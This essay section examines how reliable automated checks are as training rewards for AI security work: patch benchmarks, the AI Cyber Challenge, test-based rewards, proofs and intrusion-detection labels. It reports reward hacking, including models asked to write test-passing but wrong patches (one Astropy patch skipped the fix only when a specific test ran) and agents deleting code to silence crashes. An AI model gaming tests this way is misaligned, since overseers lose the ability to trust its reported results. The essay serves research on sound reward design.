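For each task, one fuzzer spends ten minutes varying the original PoV and another spends ten minutes exploring the program more widely. The first typically adds 33 new PoVs and the second adds four. Fuzzing also produces harmless inputs, which are used to test ordinary behaviour. A patch passes if no input causes a sanitizer error, the outputs on harmless inputs match those of the reference fix, and the project's own tests still pass.

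The table gives results for five of the 11 agents.

| Agent and model | Stops the original PoV | Stops all the PoVs | Keeps ordinary behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
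| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

The top three agents stopped more than 97% of the original PoVs but solved little more than half of the tasks. On average, the 11 agents stopped 83.1% of the original PoVs and solved 45.3% of the tasks, so checking only the original PoV inflated the solve rate by a factor of 1.83. This check also ranked the agents wrongly. GPT-5 came fourth by original PoVs stopped but eighth by tasks solved, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash.

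Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original PoV but failed a stricter check, 41 were incomplete guards near the crash. Some wrong patches from other agents deleted too much. For example, Buttercup, an agent from the DARPA contest, stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by removing the entire block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections. Raising Codex's budget from $5 to $25 per task increased its solve rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, so a lack of time or money explains few of the failures.

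PatchBench's results can also show how good a training reward each check would be. Codex passed every check on 126 tasks, but Shen and colleagues read the patches and found that about nine (7.1%) left part of the cause in place. That leaves 117 correct patches and 96 unsuccessful attempts. The table shows how many of the 96 each set of checks would accept, assuming the checks reject no correct patches.

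| Checks used | Attempts accepted | Wrong ones among them | False accepts (a) | Gap (1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PoV | 207 | 90 | 94% | 0.06 |
| All the PoVs | 174 | 57 | 59% | 0.41 |
| The same, plus project tests and a sanitizer check on harmless inputs | 144 | 27 | 28% | 0.72 |
| The same, plus outputs compared with the reference fix | 126 | 9 | 9% | 0.91 |

If the only check is the original PoV, almost every wrong patch earns the reward, so the reward barely distinguishes correct patches from wrong ones. The errors are also systematic. A guard at the crash site often earns the reward, so the model would learn to write more such guards.

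PatchBench overstates the problem for flaws in general, because it selects those whose cause is far from the crash. The false-accept rate also depends on the model. Taking PatchBench's verdicts as correct, a check that reruns the original PoV accepts 93% of Codex's unsuccessful attempts but only 69% of those by all 11 agents combined. Weaker agents often fail to stop even the original crash, which any check can detect, so a weak check becomes less useful as models improve.

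### Patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's contest used similar checks in public. For *SoK*, a review of the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran two simpler agents on the final's 63 planted flaws for comparison. They were Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a basic agent built for security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received a working PoV for each flaw. Automatic checks tested whether the program built, the PoV failed and the project's tests passed. Two people then independently reviewed the patches that passed.

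Claude Code produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected every passing patch for 20 of those flaws (37.7%). For MultiRetrieval, the figure was 26 of 57 (45.6%). Some patches stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions. One stopped a crash by no longer freeing a piece of memory, which created a memory leak. Another, in an image library, produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Running the two agents cost about $341, while reviewing their patches took two person-weeks.

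The contest awarded up to six points for a patch and up to two for a PoV, and these amounts fell by half as the deadline approached. The organisers tested each patch with the PoVs that all the teams had submitted, plus their own. A patch could therefore stop every PoV its team knew about and still fail. The rules had changed since the semi-final, in which teams needed a PoV of their own before they could submit a patch. *Two-year Recap*, an account by lkmidas, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, describes the rule on rivals' PoVs in the same way.

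Testing patches with rivals' PoVs means that progress in attack directly helps defence, because each new way of triggering a flaw becomes another test for its patch. A developer could do the same in training by saving the PoVs that models find and running them against later patches.

| Team | Patches counted | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% |
| Team Atlanta (winner) | 37 | 83.8% |
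| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% |

These rates are not directly comparable with those of the two simpler agents, because the organisers also counted redundant patches as inaccurate and excluded patches that failed the project's tests. Theori and Fuzzing Brain lost accuracy mainly through bursts of bad submissions on one or two programs, probably because they generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Shellphish may have benefited from fuzzing each patched program for five minutes before submitting, but Zhang and colleagues caution that it submitted few patches and may have had easier flaws to fix.

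The penalty for inaccurate work was mild. For each program, the organisers multiplied a team's points by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right half the time kept about 94% of its points. Theori and Fuzzing Brain lost only 7–8% overall, although this dropped Theori from second place to third. The organisers chose the formula to encourage experiments, but as a training reward it would do little to discourage guessing.

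### Tests as training rewards

Reinforcement learning on ordinary bugs uses tests in much the same way. The model reads a description of a bug (an issue), changes the code and earns the reward if the tests pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often such tests accept wrong patches. Most of the bugs are unrelated to security, but tests are also the obvious reward for security patches.

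Rajan first had AI models try to write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue, on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the developers' fix and counted the task as hackable if the two behaved differently on any input. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks (22.4%). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs, so tests that seem adequate for one model may be inadequate for a stronger one. One patch to Astropy, an astronomy library, skipped the fix only when it detected that one of two test functions was running.

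The highest rate overstates the danger, because a patch can differ from the official fix and still be right. Counting only differences on inputs stated in the issue lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The attacking model also saw the first 30 lines of the official fix, which a model in training would not see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate for differences on any input fell from 57.8% to 32.0%. In that setting, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the official fix, although Rajan had asked for wrong ones, so an audit that didn't compare patches with the official fix would have counted those 28 as cheating.

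Rajan also examined patches already used for training. The developers of SWE-smith, a collection of artificial bugs, had trained a model to imitate 5,016 recorded attempts that passed the tests. This was not reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined which attempts the model learned from. Rajan set aside patches that matched the official fix and ran 873 of the others.

| Finding | Patches | Share of the 873 |
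|---|---|---|
| Behaved differently from the official fix on at least one input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaved differently on an input that the issue described | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made the final judgement on the 169 differences. It classed 60 as wrong fixes, 91 as harmless, such as results in a different order, and 18 as unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and added 32 more, which puts the rate between 6.4% and 10.5% of accepted patches. No person checked these verdicts. This rate is not the false-accept rate a, which can't be calculated without the attempts that the tests rejected.

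Some of the accepted patches would have created security flaws. One stopped a login service from requiring an encrypted connection. Rajan's method also found 5.4% of the patches in R2E-Gym, a second training set, to be wrong. One patch there sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website when its settings forbade this. Rajan does not claim that such errors harmed the trained models, and cites an experiment on simple Python problems in which weak tests changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points.

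### Rewards that do not run the program

Testing a patch requires a version of the program that still builds. Many large collections of vulnerabilities contain only the source code of the flaw and its fix, so some researchers use rewards that do not require running the program. The simplest such reward measures how closely a patch's text matches the official fix. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. It penalises a correct patch that uses different code, and it can reward a wrong patch that looks similar. The faulty OpenSC patch would probably score well, because its mistakes are little more than an extra "not" and a limit that is one too low.

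Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, tried to reward similar meaning as well as similar text. They trained a model to repair vulnerabilities with GRPO, using the reward

reward = (text + syntax + data flow + control flow) ÷ 4

The text score is BLEU, and the syntax score compares the grammatical structure of the two patches. The data flow score compares how values pass between variables, and the control flow score compares the order in which statements can run. Each score is between 0 and 1, and code with invalid syntax gets a reward of 0. A patch with a different layout can still score well if its structure matches.

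This reward is still poor at detecting small errors that matter. Replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" can let a program read past the end of a list, but it leaves the data flow and control flow almost unchanged. A correct fix would also score poorly if it were in a different function from the official fix. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* that similarity scores treat one official fix as the only right answer. PatchBench suggests that this assumption could penalise many correct patches. Shen and colleagues used a similarity score with much the same components to detect memorised patches, and none of Codex's patches scored above 0.75, although 126 of them passed every check. Rewarding similarity could also train a model to reproduce patches it has memorised.

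Yang and colleagues report CodeBLEU scores more than 30% higher than those of earlier repair tools on two sets of vulnerabilities. CodeBLEU combines text, syntax and data flow, as the reward does. The higher scores show that the patches resemble official fixes more closely, but are only indirect evidence that the patches remove more flaws. Human reviewers rated the patches about as good as those of GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model from 2024.

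Another option is to ask an AI model whether a patch is correct. Yang and colleagues rejected this because, in earlier research, models often could not tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. Rajan tested a related skill by asking an AI judge whether a new test would catch a particular wrong patch. The judge's answer was yes in 61 cases that could be checked by running the code, and 31 of those answers were correct. The judges in ExploitGym did far better, but they had a record of an attack that had already happened, whereas a judge of patches has to predict how code will behave on inputs that nobody has run.

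People can also misjudge patches. Iannone and colleagues asked 125 students and professionals to choose one patch from each pair of AI-written patches, then falsely told them that a person had written one of the two. Participants tended to switch to the patch they believed a person had written.

### Stronger tests and their cost

If weak tests cause these errors, developers can write stronger ones. PatchBench supports this, since its full set of checks cut false accepts among Codex's attempts from 94% to 9%. Most of the work also comes before training starts. The fuzzers run once per task for about 20 minutes, and every later attempt can reuse the inputs they find. The most demanding part is the reference fix, which an expert has to review by hand. But for old flaws, developers have usually published a fix already, so trainers can again prepare the answer in advance.

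A defender patching a new flaw has no known correct fix to compare against. Sarker and Lahiri's DeepDiff uses the vulnerable program as the reference instead. It runs the unpatched and patched versions on inputs that do not trigger the flaw, and reports any change in behaviour. In the OpenSC example, the unpatched version accepts a valid name and the patched version rejects it, which exposes the mistake.

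Sarker and Lahiri tried this on 134 correct patches and 251 wrong ones, which they made by altering correct patches. Running the patched program on harmless inputs and looking only for new crashes or build failures caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing behaviour caught 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct ones. That gives a = 0.36, b = 0.18 and a gap of 0.46. Testing each patch on the inputs generated for all the patches caught 71% of the wrong ones and flagged 30% of the correct ones. The gap falls to 0.41, so in this case more testing gave a slightly weaker signal. The wrong patches contained simple slips within a single function, and subtler mistakes might be harder to catch.

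The false rejects are systematic, because some correct fixes are supposed to change what happens on harmless inputs. In another OpenSC flaw, the old program carried on after certain errors that did not crash it. The developers' fix made it stop and report them, which DeepDiff counts as a change in behaviour. The mruby flaw would cause the same problem. When the first argument is a genuine array, the old program gives a wrong answer without crashing. The agent's guard preserves that answer and the correct fix changes it, so the comparison would favour the agent's patch on these inputs. A model trained on this reward could learn to leave such faults unfixed.

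AI models can write additional tests, but those tests also need checking. In Rajan's experiment, 65 of 105 new tests (61.9%) failed on the official fix, so they would have rejected correct patches. Faulty tests like these can be removed by first running each test on the official fix, then running it on the wrong patch to see whether it detects the mistake. With both checks, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data, including the 60 described earlier.

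Human work on tests costs more. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. At that rate, preparing all 6,138 flaws in ARVO's collection would take roughly 5,200 hours, or about three years of one person's work, which a large AI developer could easily afford. Even after these repairs to SWE-bench Pro, when Rajan attacked 100 of the remaining tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 23 accepted a wrong patch.

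Stronger tests can therefore make patching trainable, at least for old flaws with known fixes, although checking a patch takes much more preparation than checking a crash. PatchBench's 9% comes from an already trained agent that could run only the original PoV while it worked. A model trained for thousands of steps against the full set of checks might learn which mistakes the checks miss, and the false-accept rate could then rise.

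## Showing that a program has no vulnerabilities

A good patch removes one flaw, but defenders would also like to know whether any others remain. The premise that a program cannot check defenders' goals is most convincing for this second goal. Saghir argues that a search for one bug gets further with a bigger budget, whereas proving that none are left "may not scale at all".

### What tests can show

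Saghir's essay builds on a famous remark by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), Dijkstra wrote that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ..." He gave the example of a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years.

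*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the remark is too strong for a function with only a few possible inputs, because someone can test them all. Dijkstra himself concluded only that testing cannot establish correctness if the tester treats the program as a black box, so the tester has to take its internal structure into account. He was arguing for proofs, not claiming that nobody can show that bugs are absent.

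Tests also give partial evidence, and a formula called the rule of three measures how much. Suppose a program fails on a share p of its inputs. The chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than 0.3% of inputs. After a million, the limit is three in a million.

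The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that the program will receive the same mix of inputs in use as in testing. An attacker breaks the second assumption. Suppose a program misbehaves only when an eight-byte field holds one particular value. The field has about 18 billion billion possible values, so a billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of including the right one. The tester would correctly conclude that the program fails on fewer than three inputs in a billion. But an attacker who works out the value from the code can make the program fail every time.

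Many fuzzers steer their inputs towards parts of the program that they have not yet reached. This finds more flaws than random testing, but it makes the tests depend on one another, so the rule of three cannot be used to calculate how much it proves when a run finds no flaws.

### Rewarding a model for answering "clean"

Careful people easily miss flaws in programs, as two contests show. Brumley led the team that won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated systems. He reports that about half of the handmade programs in it had flaws their makers did not know about, although he estimates that the contest cost $60 million to design. In the later AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

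Suppose a developer uses 100 such programs as examples of clean code and rewards a model for judging them clean. About 50 of the rewarded answers would be wrong. A model that noticed every hidden flaw but could not demonstrate any would score about 50, while a model that answered "clean" without reading the code would score 100. If the first model could prove that a program was vulnerable, the developer could correct the answer key. But a wrong answer of "clean" comes with no such evidence, so the developer would keep rewarding it until someone else found the flaw.

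These false accepts would be systematic, because the developer mostly misses flaws that are hard to find, and the model would learn to overlook them. Planting flaws gives the developer programs that are certainly flawed, but the developer still has none that are certainly clean. Brumley's audits avoid this problem by rewarding only flaws that the model demonstrates, so they train it to find flaws but not to judge when none remain.

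### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes the more general point that although a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, no observation shows that it is secure, because a later attack may succeed.

From this, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, concludes that nobody can refute a claim of insecurity. Take the claim that an account is insecure unless its password contains special characters. Refuting it would require finding a secure account whose password has none, but nobody can observe that an account is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but that does not refute the claim. One successful attack, however, can refute the claim that a measure is enough to make a system secure.

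New attacks can therefore justify new security measures, but no observation can show that an old measure is unnecessary. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) uses this argument to explain why organisations add security controls easily and seldom remove them. A model trained to give security advice could develop the same habit. If it calls a weak defence sufficient, a developer can show the mistake by breaking the defence, and penalise the model for it. The developer has no equally direct way to penalise the model for recommending more protection than is needed.

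Herley's partial solution is to state when and how a measure should make a difference. A year of data can refute "accounts with short passwords will suffer more break-ins this year", but not the open-ended claim "this password will be guessed". A developer could compare accounts with short and long passwords in a simulator and use the result as a reward.

Herley also accepts that the argument does not affect proofs that a design is sufficient. Diffie–Hellman, a method for agreeing on a secret key over a public connection, has such a proof. The proof assumes that attackers cannot do a certain calculation in a realistic time. If that assumption were false, a successful attack would show it. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, agrees that no proof covers everything about a real system. But each successful attack reveals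 something the proof left out, and researchers can then extend the proof to cover it.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Defenders who have the source code can examine it as well as observe the program from outside, but no tool can correctly report, for every program, whether it has a flaw. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property concerns what a program does, not how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. It is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right yes-or-no answer for every program.

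For example, no tool can tell, for every program, whether it will ever misuse memory. If such a tool existed, it could also determine whether any program Q ever finishes. We could write a new program that runs Q inside a safe simulator and then, if Q finishes, deliberately reads past the end of a list. The new program would misuse memory if and only if Q finishes, so checking it with the tool would tell us whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

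The theorem does not rule out a proof that one particular program is safe, and a developer who needs a safe program does not need a verdict on every possible program. The theorem also allows a tool that answers "safe" only when this is true and "unknown" when it cannot determine the answer. Computer scientists call such a tool sound. Used as a checker in training, it would make no false accepts. It would make false rejects, because some of the programs it marks "unknown" are safe, but random or systematic false rejects did much less damage than false accepts in the experiments described earlier. The model could also learn to write programs that the tool can prove safe.

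### Proof as a reward for defence

The main reply to the premise is that defenders can have a checker as clear-cut as the attacker's, if they ask for a proof. In formal verification, a person or an AI model writes a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, and a proof checker tests every step. The defender's universal goal then becomes an existential one:

∃π: the checker accepts π as a proof that the program meets its specification

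At least one valid proof exists. It may be very hard to find, but a computer can check it mechanically, just as it can run an exploit.

The specification is an exact statement of what the program must do. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), software specifications often have three parts: a condition that holds before the code runs, the code, and a condition that must hold afterwards. For the OpenSC function that looked up a position in a list without checking its length, the specification might be

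{n is any number} look up entry n {the result is entry n if it exists, and an error if it does not}

The original function has no valid proof because it reads past the end of the list when n is too large. The faulty patch has none either, because it returns an error for entries that exist, a mistake the project's tests did not detect.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. It includes the kernel, which is the small part of the proof checker that accepts or rejects each step, and the mathematical description of the computer on which the program runs. It does not include the AI model, and *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds whatever the model writes. A model in training could therefore try any number of bad proofs without earning a reward for them.

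The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the central part of an operating system, which controls access to memory and hardware). Böhme counts 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The proofs show that the code does what its specification requires, and that programs running on it cannot read or change data unless its access rules allow it.

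A proof about source code also relies on the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions and may introduce errors. Defenders can avoid taking the compiler's correctness on trust by using one that has been proved correct, such as CompCert for C, or by proving properties of the machine instructions directly.

Proof checking is fast enough for training. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that a new kernel for Lean, a widely used proof checker, can check a 2.5-million-line mathematical library in about 100 seconds. Long proofs also break down into smaller statements that the kernel can check separately, so a developer could reward a model for partial progress.

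### Proofs written by AI

The main obstacle used to be the work of writing the proofs, and early AI tools did little to reduce it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that these tools proved roughly 12–48% of the theorems they attempted. The highest figure came from a sample of only 118 theorems about CompCert. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes a small model that proved 341 of 660 theorems about seL4 (51.7%), whereas an earlier study had reached 27.1% on a different sample of seL4 theorems.

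Larger general models do much better. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested several on the same 849 proof tasks from software systems written in the language Rust.

| Model | Tasks proved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | $0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | $6.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | $13.70 |

Claude Opus 4.5 still proved 87% of 460 harder tasks, which came without supplied intermediate results, at an average cost of $52. That is about a quarter of the average cost of Mythos Preview's attempts at a V8 exploit, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Single proof steps cost less: in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification*, the average was between about $0.50 and $1.20 per statement, including preparation. By October 2026, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration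 in Program Verification* (2026) had reported a system that solved every task on two of its five benchmarks and cost up to 30.9% less than its strongest rival.

AI models have since written proofs about widely used software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, each covering one part of a library. They turned each test into a specification that covers every input under 64 megabytes, whereas a fuzzer can only sample those inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks.

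OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. A failed proof can therefore also be useful, by leading to the flaw that makes the proof impossible.

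Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. The proofs cover the code down to the level of individual machine instructions, according to *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026).

People still guide some of this work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed a human "project manager". *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof, produced by AI models with expert guidance, that covers the entire run of a compiled Linux program on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers.

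None of these projects measured how much of the models' skill came from training against proof checkers. But they show that at least one defensive task has a very accurate checker, and that models succeed at it often enough to learn from the rewards.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof is of little use if the specification is wrong or too weak. A model that wrote both the specification and the proof could specify only that the program produces some output, and then prove that. So someone else has to supply the specification, or at least check it. For crashes this is fairly easy, because almost no program is supposed to crash, and Anthropic could reuse tests that developers had already written. Published standards can also serve as specifications. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the official description of the zlib compression format.

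Rules about who may do what are harder to specify, because each program has its own. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which break such rules, and reports that the simplest methods worked best. Finding some logic bugs does not show that none remain, and neither does proving that the program never crashes.

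Sometimes nobody thinks of the rule until after attackers could have exploited its absence. Böhme gives the example of Markup, a tool for cropping pictures that Google added to Android in 2018. In 2023, researchers discovered that the part cropped out stayed in the file, so someone who had cropped a card number out of a photograph might still have shared it. The rule that cropping must delete the data is easy to state once someone has seen the need for it.

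Other attacks fall outside the mathematical description of the computer. Four years after researchers proved that seL4 keeps data confidential, others discovered Spectre, an attack on processors that run instructions ahead of time. Small differences in timing can reveal secret data, and seL4's proof did not cover timing. The proof was correct, but the real system was less secure than the proof seemed to imply. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) treats this as normal, because every security claim refers to a particular system and set of attacks, and may fail when attackers find new ones.

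Anthropic's proofs have similar limits. They cover 239 entry points to the libraries, and they assume that the program does one thing at a time and runs on a RISC-V processor, which is less common than x86. Proofs about a program also don't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

The proof checker can also be faulty. In 2026, AI agents found flaws in Lean's kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, reports that in response Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can have all of them check the same proof. Claude wrote one of these under close human supervision and proved that it is consistent, which rules out programming mistakes that would let it accept a false statement. In training, a faulty kernel would systematically accept some invalid proofs, so it would be sensible to reward only proofs that several kernels accept. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026),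 a post on a blog for mathematicians, also advises running further tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

### Old code and safer languages

Most existing software has no proof. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons: old languages such as COBOL may lack the necessary tools, proofs are expensive, and organisations may not adopt verified software even when it exists. AI mostly helps with the expense. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, curl's 178,000 lines would need about four million lines of proof. That would be a huge job for people, but Claude wrote about 45 times as much for the 123 libraries. Some kinds of code remain difficult. According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, the usual benchmarks leave out programs that do several things at once using shared memory, so high scores may overstate what models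 can do with real systems.

An approach that takes less work is to write programs in a language that prevents a whole class of flaw. Böhme identifies memory-handling errors as the main part of today's largest class of security flaws. In C and C++, programmers have to avoid these errors themselves. Memory-safe languages prevent them through compiler-enforced rules and checks made while the program runs. Rust's compiler, for example, tracks which part of a program may use each piece of memory, and rejects any code that it cannot show to be safe. Like other sound tools, it also rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite.

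Researchers can also prove that such rules work. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, reports that verifying the part of the Move language that enforces similar rules took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it.

The compiler is an excellent checker for training. It runs in seconds or minutes, costs almost nothing and covers every possible input, and nobody has to write a specification or a proof. The developer would have to forbid or separately check Rust's "unsafe" blocks, in which programmers can switch off some of the rules. A memory-safe program can still contain logic bugs or stop unexpectedly, which an attacker can use to interrupt a service. AI models found permission flaws unrelated to memory in Rocket.Chat, Temporal and Boulder, which are all written mainly in memory-safe languages.

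Translating an old C program into Rust is harder to reward than writing a new program in Rust. The compiler can confirm that the translation handles memory safely, but not that it still does everything the original did. As with a patch, the developer has to test for that or prove it.

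## Knowing whether an intrusion was caught

A program with no flaws would still let in an intruder who had a stolen password, so defenders also need to notice intruders. They do this by searching logs, where computers record logins, running programs, network connections and other events. To reward a model for judging these events correctly, a developer needs to know which ones belonged to an attack (the ground truth), but real logs seldom include this information.

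### Why real logs lack true labels

Defenders can label an attack only if they find it. The rest of the log counts as harmless by default, including any attack they missed. In training, a model would score 0 for flagging such an attack and 1 for overlooking it. As with flawed programs labelled clean, these labelling errors are systematic, so the model would learn to overlook the same attacks that existing tools and analysts miss.

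Many labels also arrive late. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, a yearly report from Google's incident-response business, intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. A company that labelled its logs after 14 days would therefore mark the first traces of about half of these intrusions as harmless. The median also leaves out intrusions that nobody has discovered. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations, while an outsider told them in 34% and the attacker did in 14%, often to demand a ransom.

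Analysts may also disagree about the same evidence. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, which describes an AI agent that classifies malicious software (malware), notes that there is no easy way to compare or standardise how different people classify threats. Developers cannot easily pool many companies' records either. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explains that data on real incidents is scarce because it is proprietary. An intruder may also delete or alter log entries, so a log that shows no sign of an attack can mean either that nothing happened or that someone removed the evidence.

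### Ten malicious events in a million

Even with perfect labels, a good detector can be almost useless because attacks are so rare. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson showed this for intrusion detection in a 1999 paper on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. Epp gives the example of a company that logs a million events a day, ten of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones.

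true alerts = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

share of alerts that are real = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

If an analyst spent five minutes on each alert, one day's alerts would take more than 800 hours. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual result as alert fatigue, in which analysts struggle to tell real threats from false alarms. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

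Rarity also spoils the most obvious reward, which is one point for each event that the model judges correctly.

| Behaviour | Malicious events caught | False alerts | Events judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "benign" | 0 of 10 | 0 | 99.999% |
| Use the detector | 9.9 of 10 | 10,000 | 99% |

The model gets a higher reward by ignoring the logs and always answering "benign" than by detecting nearly every attack. Once it does this, it also stops learning, because all the attempts in a group get the same score.

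A developer can fix this by giving malicious and harmless events equal weight. Always answering "benign" then scores 0.5 and the detector scores 0.99. But this reward barely discourages false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.001% would reduce daily false alerts from 10,000 to 10, but raise the score only from 0.990 to 0.995. The developer has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each intruder caught, which depends on how many analysts an organisation has and what it is protecting.

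### Making the labels

To get labelled data, researchers have long staged attacks on a test network and recorded the traffic. In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* that the shortage of suitable public data was the greatest obstacle to evaluating detectors that use machine learning. The best-known datasets were then about a decade old and came from simulated traffic. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan had already found that in one of these datasets, certain values of a routine counter in each network packet appeared only in the attack traffic, so a detector could score well by reading the counter, without learning anything about attacks.

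A later dataset, CICIDS2017, was meant to be more realistic, but it also has faults. In 2021, Gints Engelen, Vera Rimmer and Wouter Joosen found errors in how its makers had generated the traffic, grouped packets into connections and labelled the results. They rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic records. Maxime Lanvin and colleagues later found attacks that the makers had carried out but not labelled correctly. Developers who stage an attack know what happened, but someone still has to match the attack to the right records.

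Developers now have several ways to obtain labels, each with its own gaps.

| Source of labels | Why the developer knows the answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Staged attacks | The developer carried them out | Attacks that nobody thought to stage, and much of real staff's behaviour |
| Planted decoys | Honest users have no reason to touch them | Intruders who never touch one |
| Replayed logs | Experts have already labelled the recording | New methods, and attackers who react to the defender |
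| Questions with known answers | Someone has already solved the case | Noticing that there is a case to solve |

Decoys, such as fake passwords and tripwire files, largely avoid the base-rate problem because they raise few false alarms. But an untouched decoy does not show that a network is free of intruders. If only careless intruders touch decoys, a model trained on the resulting labels will learn to recognise careless intruders. The reader who commented on Epp's essay adds that attackers will study and target whatever checks defenders rely on. The reader advises designing systems that survive a missed intrusion, for example by replacing machines on a schedule even when no one suspects a break-in.

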